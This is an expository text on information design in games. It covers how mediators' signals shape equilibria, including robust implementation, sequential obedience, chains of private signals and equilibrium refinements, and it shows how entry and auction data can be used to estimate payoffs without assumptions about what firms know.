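Whitmeyer constructs a game in which each of two players has two actions, one of which is that player's target. Each player's target is drawn independently, with equal chances. Nature also assigns the players different roles, which we can call leader and follower, again with equal chances. A player "hits" by choosing their target and "misses" by choosing the other action.

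| | Follower hits | Follower misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader hits** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Leader misses** | −1, −2 | −1, 1 |

The leader, whose payoff is listed first, wants to hit regardless of what the follower does. The follower wants to hit if the leader hits and miss if the leader misses. Suppose the mediator gets 1 if both hit, 0 if both miss and −1/2 if only one hits.

To get 1, the mediator must recommend each player's target. A player who learns only the target still thinks that she is equally likely to be the leader or the follower, so she averages the payoffs of the two roles:

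| | Player 2 hits | Player 2 misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 hits** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Player 1 misses** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both players obeying is an equilibrium, and so is both doing the opposite. In either case, a player who deviates alone loses 1. In another equilibrium, each player hits half the time, and the mediator gets ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 − ½ × ½ = 0, the same as when both always miss.

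If the mediator also reveals the roles, the leader hits whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and hits too. This is the only equilibrium, so the mediator is certain to get 1.

A recommendation cannot also convey whether a player leads or follows. Each player has only two actions, so the mediator has only two possible recommendations and needs both to indicate which action is the target. The proof that recommendations are enough merges all messages that lead to the same action, such as "your target is top and you lead" and "your target is top and you follow". Merging them preserves the equilibrium the mediator wants, but it also creates the equilibrium in which both players miss their targets.

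### How optimistic the mediator must be

A mediator that does not know which equilibrium the players will choose can judge a rule by the set of payoffs it might get. Whitmeyer considers every continuous way of turning such a set into a single value between its worst and best payoffs. When the state is unknown, the mediator can safely restrict itself to recommendations that the players obey in every game only if that value is always the best payoff.

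Even slight pessimism breaks the result. A mediator that puts 99% of the weight on its best payoff and 1% on its worst would value the recommendations in the target game at 0.99 and revealing the roles at 1. The proof extends this example. If a mediator ever values a set of payoffs below its maximum, Whitmeyer builds a game with more actions in which recommending the targets produces nearly the same set, while revealing the roles leaves only the best payoff.

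When payoffs are known, a mediator that expects the players to choose the equilibrium worst for it also loses nothing by making only recommendations that they will obey. The mediator has no facts to reveal, so the players can always ignore it and play the Nash equilibrium that gives it the lowest payoff. It can guarantee that payoff by drawing each player's recommendation independently from that equilibrium, because neither recommendation then reveals anything about the other.

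Some intermediate attitudes also work. For example, a mediator could value a rule at the larger of two numbers: its worst payoff, and its best payoff minus a fixed safety margin. A simple average of the best and worst payoffs does not work in every game.

To show how a mediator with known payoffs can benefit from sending more detailed messages, Whitmeyer uses a version of chicken from a 2002 paper by Indrajit Ray:

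| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 chickens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 dares** | 4/3, 4/3 | 7, 2 |
| **Player 1 chickens** | 2, 7 | 5, 5 |

A player should dare if the other dares with probability below 3/4. Suppose the mediator recommends dare/dare with probability 1/8 and each outcome in which only one player dares with probability 7/16. A player who hears "dare" believes there is a 2/9 chance that the other also heard "dare", and a player who hears "chicken" is certain that the other heard "dare", so both are willing to obey.

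The players are also willing to do the opposite of what the mediator recommends. If the other player reverses every recommendation, a player who hears "dare" expects the other to dare with probability 7/9. This is above 3/4, the point at which chickening becomes better, so she chickens. A player who hears "chicken" is sure that the other will chicken, so she dares. When both players reverse their recommendations, chicken/chicken replaces dare/dare and each player's average payoff rises from 4.10 to 4.56, so they may well prefer this equilibrium.

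The mediator can prevent the reversal by giving player 1 two versions of "chicken" and player 2 two versions of "dare":

| | Player 2 hears "dare A" | Player 2 hears "dare B" | Player 2 hears "chicken" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 hears "dare"** | 14/112 | 0 | 49/112 |
| **Player 1 hears "chicken A"** | 33/112 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1 hears "chicken B"** | 0 | 16/112 | 0 |

If both obey, the outcomes have the same probabilities as before. But if player 1 reversed her recommendations, player 2 would expect her to dare with probability 33/47, or about 0.70, after hearing "dare A". This is below 3/4, so he would dare as recommended instead of reversing. Under these messages, no equilibrium produces chicken/chicken more than 1/16 of the time, compared with 1/8 when the players reversed the simpler recommendations.

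### When firms may refuse to invest

In the investment game with x = 0.55 and e = 0.1, a public signal can make both firms invest 72.2% of the time in the bad state if they play the mediator's preferred equilibrium. A firm that invests after hearing "invest" earns zero on average if the other firm also invests, but loses 0.1 on average if it invests alone. Therefore, under the same signal, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever invests.

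This problem arises because the investments are complements. When e is −0.1, a firm that hears "don't invest" under the best rule knows the state is bad and stays out. A firm that hears "invest" would gain if the other firm invested less often than the mediator recommended. If the mediator recommends investment in the bad state slightly less than 45% of the time, obedience is the only equilibrium.

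With complements, a cautious government might plan for the equilibrium with the least investment. That equilibrium is a natural prediction if the firms currently don't invest and will start only if they have a compelling reason. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) likewise assumes that agents hold the most cautious belief about how many others will cooperate.

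With a public signal, the government must then make investing profitable even for a firm that expects to invest alone. This limits investment in the bad state to just under 55%, the same as with a single firm.

Private recommendations do better. The government can persuade firm 1 to invest alone and then use firm 1's investment to persuade firm 2. It always recommends investment in the good state. In the bad state, it recommends investment to firm 1 just under 55% of the time, and to firm 2 in all of those cases and some others. Firm 2 gets the extra 0.1 whenever firm 1 invests, so it obeys if its own rate of investment in the bad state is below

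0.55 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.705.

On average, the two firms then invest almost 62.8% of the time in the bad state, and obedience is the only equilibrium.

### Sequential obedience

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, generalise this idea by letting the order be random. For each state, the mediator assigns probabilities to ordered lists of the players who will act. With two firms, the possible lists are nobody, firm 1 alone, firm 2 alone, firm 1 then firm 2, and firm 2 then firm 1.

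A rule satisfies sequential obedience if every player who is ever told to act strictly gains on average by acting when she expects only the players before her on the list to act. She does not know her place on the list. The order is used only to check the rule, since all players still act simultaneously.

Suppose both firms always invest in the good state, both invest with probability b in the bad state, and each order is equally likely. A firm then counts on the extra e only half the time, when it comes second. Its condition is

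x + e/2 − b + (e/2)b > 0, which simplifies to b < (x + e/2)/(1 − e/2).

With x = 0.55 and e = 0.1, the limit is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.632. The mediator can get as close to this limit as it likes but cannot reach it, because at the limit the firms would be indifferent and might stay out.

| Signals | Equilibrium | Minimum belief that the state is good | Limit on b | Overall probability of investing |
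| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Best for the mediator | 0.581 | 0.722 | 0.861 |
| Private, random order | Worst for the mediator | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.816 |
| Private, firm 1 first | Worst for the mediator | 0.645 for firm 1, 0.587 for firm 2 | 0.628 on average | 0.814 |
| Public | Worst for the mediator | 0.645 | 0.55 | 0.775 |

At the limit of 0.632, a firm that is told to invest expects to gain 0.05 if the other firm invests and lose 0.05 if the other stays out. Investing is then only just risk dominant, meaning it is at least as good as staying out when the other firm is equally likely to invest or stay out. To rule out the bad equilibrium, the mediator has to leave the firms some profit. Each earns about 0.041 in expectation, compared with nothing under the public signal that is best for the mediator.

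The mediator can guarantee more investment as e grows. If the firms play the equilibrium the mediator prefers, the mediator can get both to always invest once e reaches 0.225. For both to always invest in every equilibrium, e must be above 0.45.

### Checking the bound

The mediator can secure an outcome in its worst equilibrium only if the outcome satisfies sequential obedience. Suppose that, under any given information structure, nobody invests at first. The firms then take turns, each switching to investment after every signal at which investing is strictly profitable given the switches so far. Because the investments are complements, no firm wants to switch back, and the process leads to the equilibrium with the least investment.

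Each combination of signals gives an order in which the firms switched. Each firm gained by switching, even assuming that only the firms before it had switched. Averaging these gains over the firm's signals gives the sequential obedience condition. The proof that recommendations are enough averages the obedience constraints in the same way.

Morris and colleagues prove that sequential obedience is also sufficient under further conditions, which all hold here. The firms have two actions each, their investments are complements, and investing is profitable in the good state whatever the other firm does. Both firms sometimes invest in that state. The rule also respects the prior, and it satisfies ordinary obedience because a firm that hears "don't invest" knows that the state is bad.

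We can use a potential to show that no other rule guarantees more investment. A potential assigns a number to each outcome and state. When one firm starts investing and no other firm changes its choice, this number changes by exactly that firm's gain or loss.

| State | Neither invests | One invests | Both invest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −1.9 |

When both firms invest, the potential includes e only once, because only the second firm to switch gains from the other's investment. The total is therefore the same whichever firm switches first.

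The optimality theorem by Morris and colleagues requires the potential with one investor to be at most half the potential with two. This holds because 0.55 is less than 0.6 and −1 is less than −0.95. A similar condition on the mediator's value also holds, since one investment is worth half as much to it as two. Under these conditions, the mediator does best by having the firms always act alike, and it can secure such a rule if the average potential when they invest is positive:

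½ × 1.2 − ½ × 1.9b > 0.

This again gives b < 1.2/1.9 ≈ 0.632, so even a rule that has only one firm invest in some cases cannot do better.

When the mediator must plan for the worst equilibrium, the firms should also act alike in an example where their costs differ. Investing costs 7 for firm 1 and 8 for firm 2. A firm that invests gains 9 in the good state, which has probability 1/2, and another 3 if the other firm also invests. If the mediator can choose the equilibrium, it does best to have firm 1 always invest and firm 2 invest always in the good state and 80% of the time in the bad state, for an average of 1.9 investors. If the firms may play the worst equilibrium, the mediator can secure an average of at most just under 1.5, by having both invest in the good state and nearly half the time in the bad state.

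In this example, firm 1 must come first two-thirds of the time. It then expects to gain 2 × ⅔ + 5 × ⅓ = 3 in the good state and lose 7 × ⅔ + 4 × ⅓ = 6 in the bad state. Firm 2 has higher costs but comes second more often, and its expected gain and loss are also 3 and 6. Each firm therefore breaks even when investment in the bad state is half as likely as in the good state.

### A chain of signals

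Telling both firms to invest doesn't guarantee that they will. Morris and colleagues guarantee investment by building a chain of private signals from the random order. The idea goes back to Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 "electronic mail game", in which two players send confirmations back and forth but can never be completely sure what the other knows.

Suppose the mediator wants both firms to invest 62% of the time in the bad state, when x is 0.55 and e is 0.1. In the other 38% of cases, it announces that the state is bad. Otherwise, it privately sends each firm a number:

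1. It draws m from 0, 1, 2 and so on, with each number slightly less likely than the one before.
2. It puts the firms in a random order, then sends m + 1 to the first firm and m + 2 to the second.
3. In a small fraction of cases where the state is good, it ignores these steps and sends 1 to both firms. This fraction is small, but much larger than the probability of any particular m.

A firm that receives 1 is almost certain that the state is good, so it invests whatever it expects the other to do. A firm that receives 2 is about equally likely to have come first or second. If it came second, the other firm received 1 and will invest. If it came first, the other received 3 and might stay out. Even in that case, investing earns the firm about

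0.617 × 0.55 − 0.383 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.007.

The firm therefore invests. A firm that receives 3 can then count on a firm that receives 2 to invest, and the same reasoning applies to every later number. In the only equilibrium, both firms invest whatever number they receive. If the mediator aimed for 64% instead, the same calculation would give about −0.005, and the chain of reasoning would stop after the first signal.

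A long enough finite chain of signals achieves the same result as an infinite one. But the signals must stay private. Morris and colleagues show that if the firms might share their signals in the way that is worst for the mediator, the mediator can do no better than with a public signal. In this example, that would reduce the limit from 0.632 to 0.55.

The gap between favourable and unfavourable play can be much larger. Bergemann and Morris describe a game in which each player gets x if both invest, but a player who invests alone loses 1, except in a rare good state where player 1 gets x even when investing alone. Only player 1 knows the state. With favourable play, both can always invest without help from the mediator. But if the good state has probability 1% and x is 0.5, a chain of signals can guarantee investment only about 2% of the time, and a public signal only about 1.5%.

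These limits apply when the mediator speaks once and the players then act simultaneously. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, study coordination games with two actions in which the mediator can release information over time. It stays silent while players choose its preferred action, but if they start to switch away from it, the mediator releases public information that is inconclusive about the state. They prove that this policy makes the mediator's preferred equilibrium the only one. The mediator also has no reason to abandon the policy later, so it doesn't need to commit to it in advance.

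### Choosing beliefs instead of signals

Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, describe an information structure by the beliefs it produces about the state, about the other player's beliefs, and so on. They first determine which combinations of these beliefs a mediator can induce, then choose among them. Their method works with different assumptions about which equilibrium the players choose because it keeps information that would be lost if messages were merged.

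The solution includes a version of the concave curve used for a single player. In the investment game, for example, the mediator can first make a public announcement, which moves the firms' shared belief that the state is good, and then use private signals to get as much investment as possible at that belief.

The mediator can use a chain of signals to guarantee that both firms invest if the public belief is above 0.613. The remaining problem is the one-firm problem with this threshold instead of 0.645, so the firms invest with probability close to 0.5/0.613 = 0.816.

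Mathevet and colleagues also use their method to solve an investment game with two identical players under unfavourable play. Morris and colleagues note that the information structure in that solution is much smaller than a finite version of their own chain. However, the sequential obedience condition of Morris and colleagues requires only a finite linear program, whereas the other method uses beliefs about beliefs, which continue without end. For games with more than two actions, they show that a version of sequential obedience is still necessary, but they do not know when it is sufficient.

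### Recommendations that are never sent

Obedience has another weakness when some combinations of recommendations have probability zero. A player may be willing to obey only because she is certain that one of these combinations will never occur.

The hawk-dove game with C equal to V has this problem, because hawk is better than dove against a dove and equally good against a hawk. The mediator can still recommend "dove" to player 1 and "hawk" to player 2, because player 1 then gets 0 whatever she does. If there were any chance that player 2 would play dove, player 1 would strictly prefer hawk.

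For games with known payoffs, *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (Kline, Huang and Man, 2026) rules out such recommendations by adding noise to the mediator's rule. A correlated equilibrium is correlated perfect if there are rules arbitrarily close to it that recommend every combination of actions with positive probability, and under which the players would still follow every recommendation they might receive in the original equilibrium. Such an equilibrium never uses a weakly dominated action, which is one that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse. In the hawk-dove example, hawk/hawk is the only equilibrium that remains.

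Noise doesn't solve the traffic-light problem. Even with a little noise, drivers still strictly prefer to obey a fair traffic light if they expect others to obey, and to do the opposite if they expect others to do the opposite.

Kline and colleagues illustrate their definition with a game that Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1996:

| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y | Player 2: Z |
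| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1: X** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Y** | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | −2, 1 |
| **Player 1: Z** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | 1, −2 |

One correlated perfect equilibrium always recommends X to player 1, and Y or Z to player 2 with equal probability. Another reverses the players' roles. If the mediator chooses between these two equilibria by a coin toss the players don't see, the result is still a correlated equilibrium but is not correlated perfect.

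Under the mixed rule, the mediator sometimes tells each player to play Y or Z. When noise makes both players choose from these two actions, their payoffs always add up to −1, so at least one of them loses on average and would rather play X. The set of correlated perfect equilibria is therefore not always convex, although Kline and colleagues show that it consists of finitely many convex pieces.

Older refinements attribute the noise to players' mistakes instead of the mediator's rule. They allow different outcomes in this game:

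| Refinement | Source of the noise | Outcomes allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable correlated equilibrium (Roger Myerson, 1986) | Players' mistakes, which may be correlated, with mistakes by larger groups much rarer | Every correlated equilibrium |
| Correlated perfect equilibrium | The mediator's rule, with any correlation | Correlated equilibria in which at least one particular player always hears X |
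| Perfect direct correlated equilibrium (Dhillon and Mertens, 1996) | Players' independent mistakes | Only X/X |

Independent mistakes rule out even the equilibrium in which player 1 always hears X. Player 2 will follow Y only if he thinks player 1's mistakes lead to Z at least twice as often as to Y, and will follow Z only if he thinks the reverse. Player 1 always hears the same recommendation, so her mistakes can't depend on what player 2 hears. Noise in the mediator's rule can depend on it, so Z can be the more likely error when player 2 hears Y, and Y when he hears Z.

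Dhillon and Mertens also defined a broader version of their refinement in which the mediator can send any messages, and it allows some outcomes that recommendations alone cannot produce. In 2022, Xiao Luo, Yongchuan Qiao and Yang Sun proposed a refinement for which recommendations are enough, because players may hold different beliefs about one another's mistakes, depending on the messages they receive. Kline and colleagues instead require everyone's beliefs to come from the same noisy rule. Their refinement agrees with the 2022 one when the mediator sends only recommendations and all players have the same beliefs about mistakes.

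## Reading an entry game from data

An economist who studies an industry can usually see which firms entered a market, but must infer their payoffs from those decisions without knowing what the firms knew when they made them. This reverses the problem considered so far, in which the payoffs were known and the question was which outcomes a mediator can induce. Here the mediator is only a way to account for every possible information structure.

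Suppose an analyst has records from many similar markets, in each of which two firms chose whether to enter. Entering alone pays 0.8 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, the states are equally likely, and staying out pays 0. A rival's entry costs an entrant d in either state. The analyst wants to find d but sees only how often the firms entered:

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
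| **Firm 1 enters** | 30% | 10% |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 10% | 50% |

### Which losses fit the data

Let g be the probability that the state is good and firm 1 enters. Firm 1 enters 40% of the time, so the probability that it enters in the bad state is 0.4 − g. It obeys "enter" if

0.8g − (0.4 − g) − 0.3d ≥ 0, which simplifies to 0.3d ≤ 1.8g − 0.4.

The right side is largest when the firm enters only in the good state, so that g = 0.4. This gives 0.3d ≤ 0.32, so d can be at most 16/15, or about 1.07.

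A single outcome distribution shows that every smaller loss fits too:

| State | Both enter | Only firm 1 enters | Only firm 2 enters | Neither enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 1/2, as the prior requires, and the columns match the data. A firm obeys "enter" if d is at most 16/15. It obeys "stay out" for any loss d ≥ 0, because entering instead would change its expected payoff by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.1d = −0.42 − 0.1d. The data therefore fit every d from 0 to 16/15.

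If d is below 0.8, a firm that stayed out in the good state missed a profit, so it cannot have known that the state was good. If d is above 0.8, two firms that entered together both lost money, so neither can have been sure that the other would enter. At the upper limit, d = 16/15, an entrant knows that the state is good and thinks its rival will enter with probability 3/4, so its expected profit is 0.8 − ¾ × 16/15 = 0.

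The lower limit of 0 comes from the assumption that a rival's entry does harm. Without that assumption, the same distribution would satisfy obedience even if each entrant gained as much as 4.2 from the other's presence. The firms often enter together, which could be because they benefit from each other or because they both learned that the state was good.

### The cost of assuming what firms know

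Analysts have usually dealt with this problem by assuming a particular information structure. Suppose an analyst assumes that both firms know the state and nothing else. Then neither firm enters in the bad state, so all the entry in the data comes from the good state. In the good state, both firms must enter 60% of the time and exactly one must enter the other 40%.

If d were below 0.8, both firms would always enter in the good state, and each would enter 50% of the time overall. If d were above 0.8, the good state would be a game of chicken. Exactly one firm enters in each of its pure equilibria. Its mixed equilibrium sometimes leaves the market empty, which never happens in the good state in the data. No mixture of these equilibria fits the data.

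That leaves only d = 0.8. Entering against a rival then gives a firm a payoff of exactly 0, so joint entry and entry by either firm alone are all equilibria, and firms in different markets can play different ones.

If the analyst instead assumes that the firms know nothing about the state, entering alone is worth −0.1 on average, and a rival's entry lowers that further. Neither firm should ever enter, so no loss d fits the observed entry. An analyst who kept this assumption but let d be negative would conclude that each entrant gains between 0.13 and 0.6 from the other's presence, because only such a gain could make entry worthwhile for uninformed firms.

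The data are the same in each case, so the precision of the estimate 0.8 comes entirely from the assumption about information. If the true loss is 0.2, the analyst overstates it fourfold, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake because the model fits perfectly. An entrant's profit in the good state when its rival also enters could be anything from −0.27 to 0.8, but the analyst would report 0.

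*Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) shows how such a mistake can make competition look too mild. In its example, each firm's profit from entering alone is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and a rival's entry lowers that profit by 0.5. If each firm knows only its own profit from entering alone, it enters when that profit is above 0.2. This happens 40% of the time, so both firms enter 16% of the time.

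An analyst who wrongly assumes that the firms know each other's profits will think that both enter only when each can make money despite the other. If both enter 16% of the time, the analyst will conclude that the loss is 0.2. Fully informed firms never enter together by mistake, so the analyst takes frequent joint entry as a sign that rivals do little harm. Allowing for any additional information the firms might have gives a wide range, from 0.33 to 1, that contains the true value. The upper end is the largest loss that Magnolfi and Roncoroni consider.

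### Estimation without knowing the information

An analyst can estimate payoffs by using a linear program to check, for each candidate value, whether some Bayes correlated equilibrium reproduces the observed frequencies. The analyst keeps every value that passes, then widens the set to allow for sampling error.

The firms need not have had the same information or played the same equilibrium in every market. Data from different markets are a mixture of outcomes, and the mixture is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium because the set of these equilibria is convex. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis, 2017) uses this property to study auctions, where records show the bids but rarely what the bidders knew.

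Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Morris asked how low an auction's revenue could be, given the distribution of bidders' values. Tamer and colleagues start with the bids and ask which distributions of values could have produced them. For each combination of bids, they use a linear program to look for probabilities of the underlying values that would make every bidder willing to bid as observed. In one of their examples, an earlier bound that does not use the distribution of bids is twice as wide as the set of values that fit the data.

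The method has been applied to auctions of offshore oil leases in the United States, where it bounds the distribution of values. A similar linear program can bound the revenue that different auction rules would have raised. It imposes obedience under both the old rules and the new ones, and the analyst does not need to work out what the bidders knew.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni use their method to find out whether large shopping malls drive out local supermarkets. They study 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013, 63 of which had a large mall. The players are cooperatives, independent Italian groups and French groups, and each chooses whether to operate at least one large supermarket in a market. They assume that each player knows at least its own payoffs.

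The table gives 95% confidence intervals for a mall's effect on each player's profit. The effects are in standard deviations of the part of profit that the analyst cannot observe.

| Player | At least own payoffs known | All payoffs known | Only own payoffs known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperatives | −3.26 to 1.79 | −2.37 to 0.45 | −2.03 to −1.19 |
| Italian groups | −3.77 to 1.49 | −2.63 to −0.53 | −1.46 to −0.42 |
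| French groups | −2.94 to 1.02 | −4.39 to −0.19 | −1.30 to −0.46 |

An analyst who assumed that players knew only their own payoffs would conclude that malls hurt all three. With the weaker assumption, a mall could help or harm any of them. (In theory, the second column's ranges should lie inside the first's. Magnolfi and Roncoroni suggest that sampling error, or a false assumption of complete information, explains why the French range does not.)

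The estimates of competition between supermarkets follow the pattern in the simple example. Assuming that players know all payoffs mostly makes competition look milder and rules out large losses that the weaker assumption allows. Assuming that they know only their own payoffs leads to estimates of very weak competition or even gains from a rival's presence, much as assuming uninformed firms did in the example with d. The version that produced these gains also assumes that the players' unobserved profits are independent, which may contribute to the result.

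These differences affect policy advice. Eight small markets had a mall but no large supermarket outside it. With complete information, the model predicts that removing the malls would raise the probability that at least two of the three players enter. With the weaker assumption, that probability could rise or fall. *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (Grieco, 2014), an earlier study of grocery stores, also found that restrictive assumptions about information can give qualitatively misleading predictions.

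### Is the set too wide to be useful?

If d can be anywhere from 0 to 16/15, a rival might do no harm or might turn a good market into a loss. That range may be too wide to help a regulator, and the same concern applies to the results for Italian malls.

More varied data can narrow the range of estimates. Magnolfi and Roncoroni simulate a game in which a rival's entry lowers a firm's profit by 1 and the analyst can observe a characteristic of each firm that affects only that firm's profit. The estimated loss from a rival's entry is between 0.82 and 2.19 when this characteristic takes the values −1, 0 and 1, but between 0.88 and 1.06 when it takes the values −3, 0 and 3. Extreme values make a firm's decision almost certain, so the analyst can see how its rival responds without guessing what the rival expected.

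However, better data will not remove all the uncertainty about policy. When Magnolfi and Roncoroni fixed the payoffs at their best-fitting values, the ranges for their predictions shrank by only about 30% on average, because most of the width came from the many equilibria that remained possible. When they also assumed that removing a mall would not change what the supermarkets knew, the ranges at those payoffs narrowed by another 20% on average.

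### Assuming a minimum of information

An analyst can also assume that firms know certain facts and possibly more. Since prior information can only shrink the set of Bayes correlated equilibria, this assumption can rule out values of d but never add any.

In the entry example, suppose firm 1 knows at least the state, and firm 2 may know anything or nothing. Firm 1 enters only in the good state, and because it enters 40% of the time, it must stay out in the good state with probability 0.1. It does so only if it expects firm 2 to enter and d is at least 0.8. The distribution in the second table still works for every d from 0.8 to 16/15, so this is the new range. Assuming that firm 2 also knows at least the state does not narrow the range further.

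The earlier answer of exactly 0.8 holds only if the firms knew the state and nothing else. If they might also have had private hints about each other's plans, they could have entered together at a higher d, much as a mediator can correlate the drivers' actions in chicken.

### Assuming that firms have no regrets

Obedience allows a firm to regret its decision once it sees what its rival did. A restaurant chain with such regrets could later close a branch or open one. Koh (2023), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, proposes a stricter condition for markets where firms' decisions have settled. In a Bayes stable equilibrium, the mediator announces both recommendations publicly, and each player must still want to obey. The obedience constraints must therefore hold separately for every pair of actions, rather than on average over what the other player might do.

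In the entry example, if two firms see each other enter, neither can expect to lose money. Even if they enter together only in the good state, this requires 0.8 − d ≥ 0, so d is at most 0.8.

Every smaller loss is also consistent with the data. Suppose the state is good whenever both firms enter, with probability 5/9 when only one enters, and with probability about 0.18 when neither does. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these probabilities average to the prior of 1/2. A lone entrant breaks even, so its rival has no reason to join it, and neither firm wants to enter an empty market.

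Stability also rules out a negative d, which ordinary obedience could not. If a lone entrant is not losing money and its rival would benefit from the entrant's presence, the rival should enter as well. The data contain markets with only one entrant, so the firms cannot benefit from each other.

| What the analyst assumes | Losses d that fit |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the firms' information | 0 to 16/15 |
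| At least one firm knows the state | 0.8 to 16/15 |
| Each firm sees the other's decision and has no regrets | 0 to 0.8 |
| At least one firm knows the state, and neither has regrets | 0.8 |
| Both firms know the state and nothing else | 0.8 |
| Neither firm knows anything about the state | None |

The combination in the fourth row gives the same answer as the fifth but allows the firms to have additional information.

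Koh applies this approach to McDonald's and Burger King in 54,940 urban census tracts in the United States in 2010. Neither chain was present in 74% of tracts, only McDonald's in 15%, only Burger King in 6%, and both in 5%. Their decisions rarely changed. Between 1997 and 2019, a tract with a McDonald's still had one three years later 95% of the time, and a tract with a Burger King still had one 92% of the time.

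The table shows 95% confidence ranges for the effect of Burger King's presence on McDonald's profit. The units are again standard deviations of unobserved profit, which each chain may or may not know.

| Minimum information | Bayes stable equilibrium | Bayes correlated equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.83 to 1.62 | −4.83 to 1.92 |
| McDonald's knows its own unobserved profit | −0.89 to −0.14 | −4.85 to −0.17 |
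| Each chain knows its own unobserved profit | No value fits | −4.85 to −2.11 |

If the analyst assumes nothing about information, even stability does not show whether Burger King helps or harms McDonald's. The assumption in the second row is enough to give a fairly narrow, negative range for this effect. It is also plausible, because McDonald's is known for its market research and other restaurants have tried to profit from that research by opening nearby.

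The usual assumption that each chain knows its own profit is too strong. Under stability, any value consistent with this assumption would have to lie both between −0.89 and −0.14 and between −4.85 and −2.11. These ranges do not overlap, so no value fits. Koh notes that a mistake elsewhere in the model, such as in the form of the payoffs, could also produce this result.

The narrower ranges give a more useful policy prediction. McDonald's was present in 30% of the 185 urban tracts in Mississippi that the government classed as food deserts. Bayes stable equilibrium with an informed McDonald's predicts that better access to supermarkets would reduce this share to between 4% and 23%, a fall of at least 7 percentage points. Bayes correlated equilibrium with the same minimum information allows anything from 0% to 67%.

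Stability is a reasonable assumption only if firms can reverse their decisions cheaply. Koh treats the costs of opening and closing restaurants as negligible compared with long-run profits. If closing is expensive, a branch may stay open for years even though its owner regrets opening it, so the wider range is safer. Some games, such as matching pennies, have no stable outcome because the loser always wants to switch.

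### Assuming that firms pay for information

Firms often have to pay for information, and they would not pay for any that made no difference to their decisions. This might seem to rule out many of the strange information structures that make the set so wide.

*Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) shows what costly learning adds to obedience. It assumes that players can choose freely what to learn, that learning nothing has no cost, and that more informative signals always cost more. Any outcome must then also satisfy a condition called separation. If two recommendations lead a player to different beliefs, no single action can be a best response under both. Otherwise, players could reduce their information costs by taking that action in either case without learning which recommendation applied.

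Separation can rule out many outcomes. In the paper's example, two investors each choose between project A, project B and leaving their money in the market. When both fund the same project, each gets 2 if it is the better one and 1 if it is not. In every other case, both get 0. A mediator could sometimes tell both investors to choose the market and sometimes tell both to fund the same project, and they would obey. But an investor told to choose the market would do just as well by funding a project, so separation fails.

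This depends on an exact tie. If the market pays slightly less than 0, nobody will leave money there under either condition. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, players who pay for information can get arbitrarily close to any Bayes correlated equilibrium. Making information costly therefore does little to meet the objection that the set is too wide.

In the entry example, the separation condition removes only one point. When d is exactly 16/15, a firm told to enter expects to earn 0, so it could stay out whatever it heard and save the cost of the information. When d is smaller, the firm strictly prefers to follow either recommendation, so separation holds.

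Information costs make more difference to the firms' profits. If d is 0.4 and the firms enter only in the good state, each earns 0.32 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average before paying for information. Without any information, a firm could stay out and earn 0, so each firm might have spent almost all of the 0.2 on information, and we cannot tell from entry records how much it kept.

This can change what a government should do. Denti and Ravid consider a financial institution that fails if enough investors attack it. A government that prepares for the worst case may want to strengthen the institution if it thinks the investors' information is fixed. If it thinks the investors choose what to learn and pay for it, strengthening the institution does not improve the worst case.
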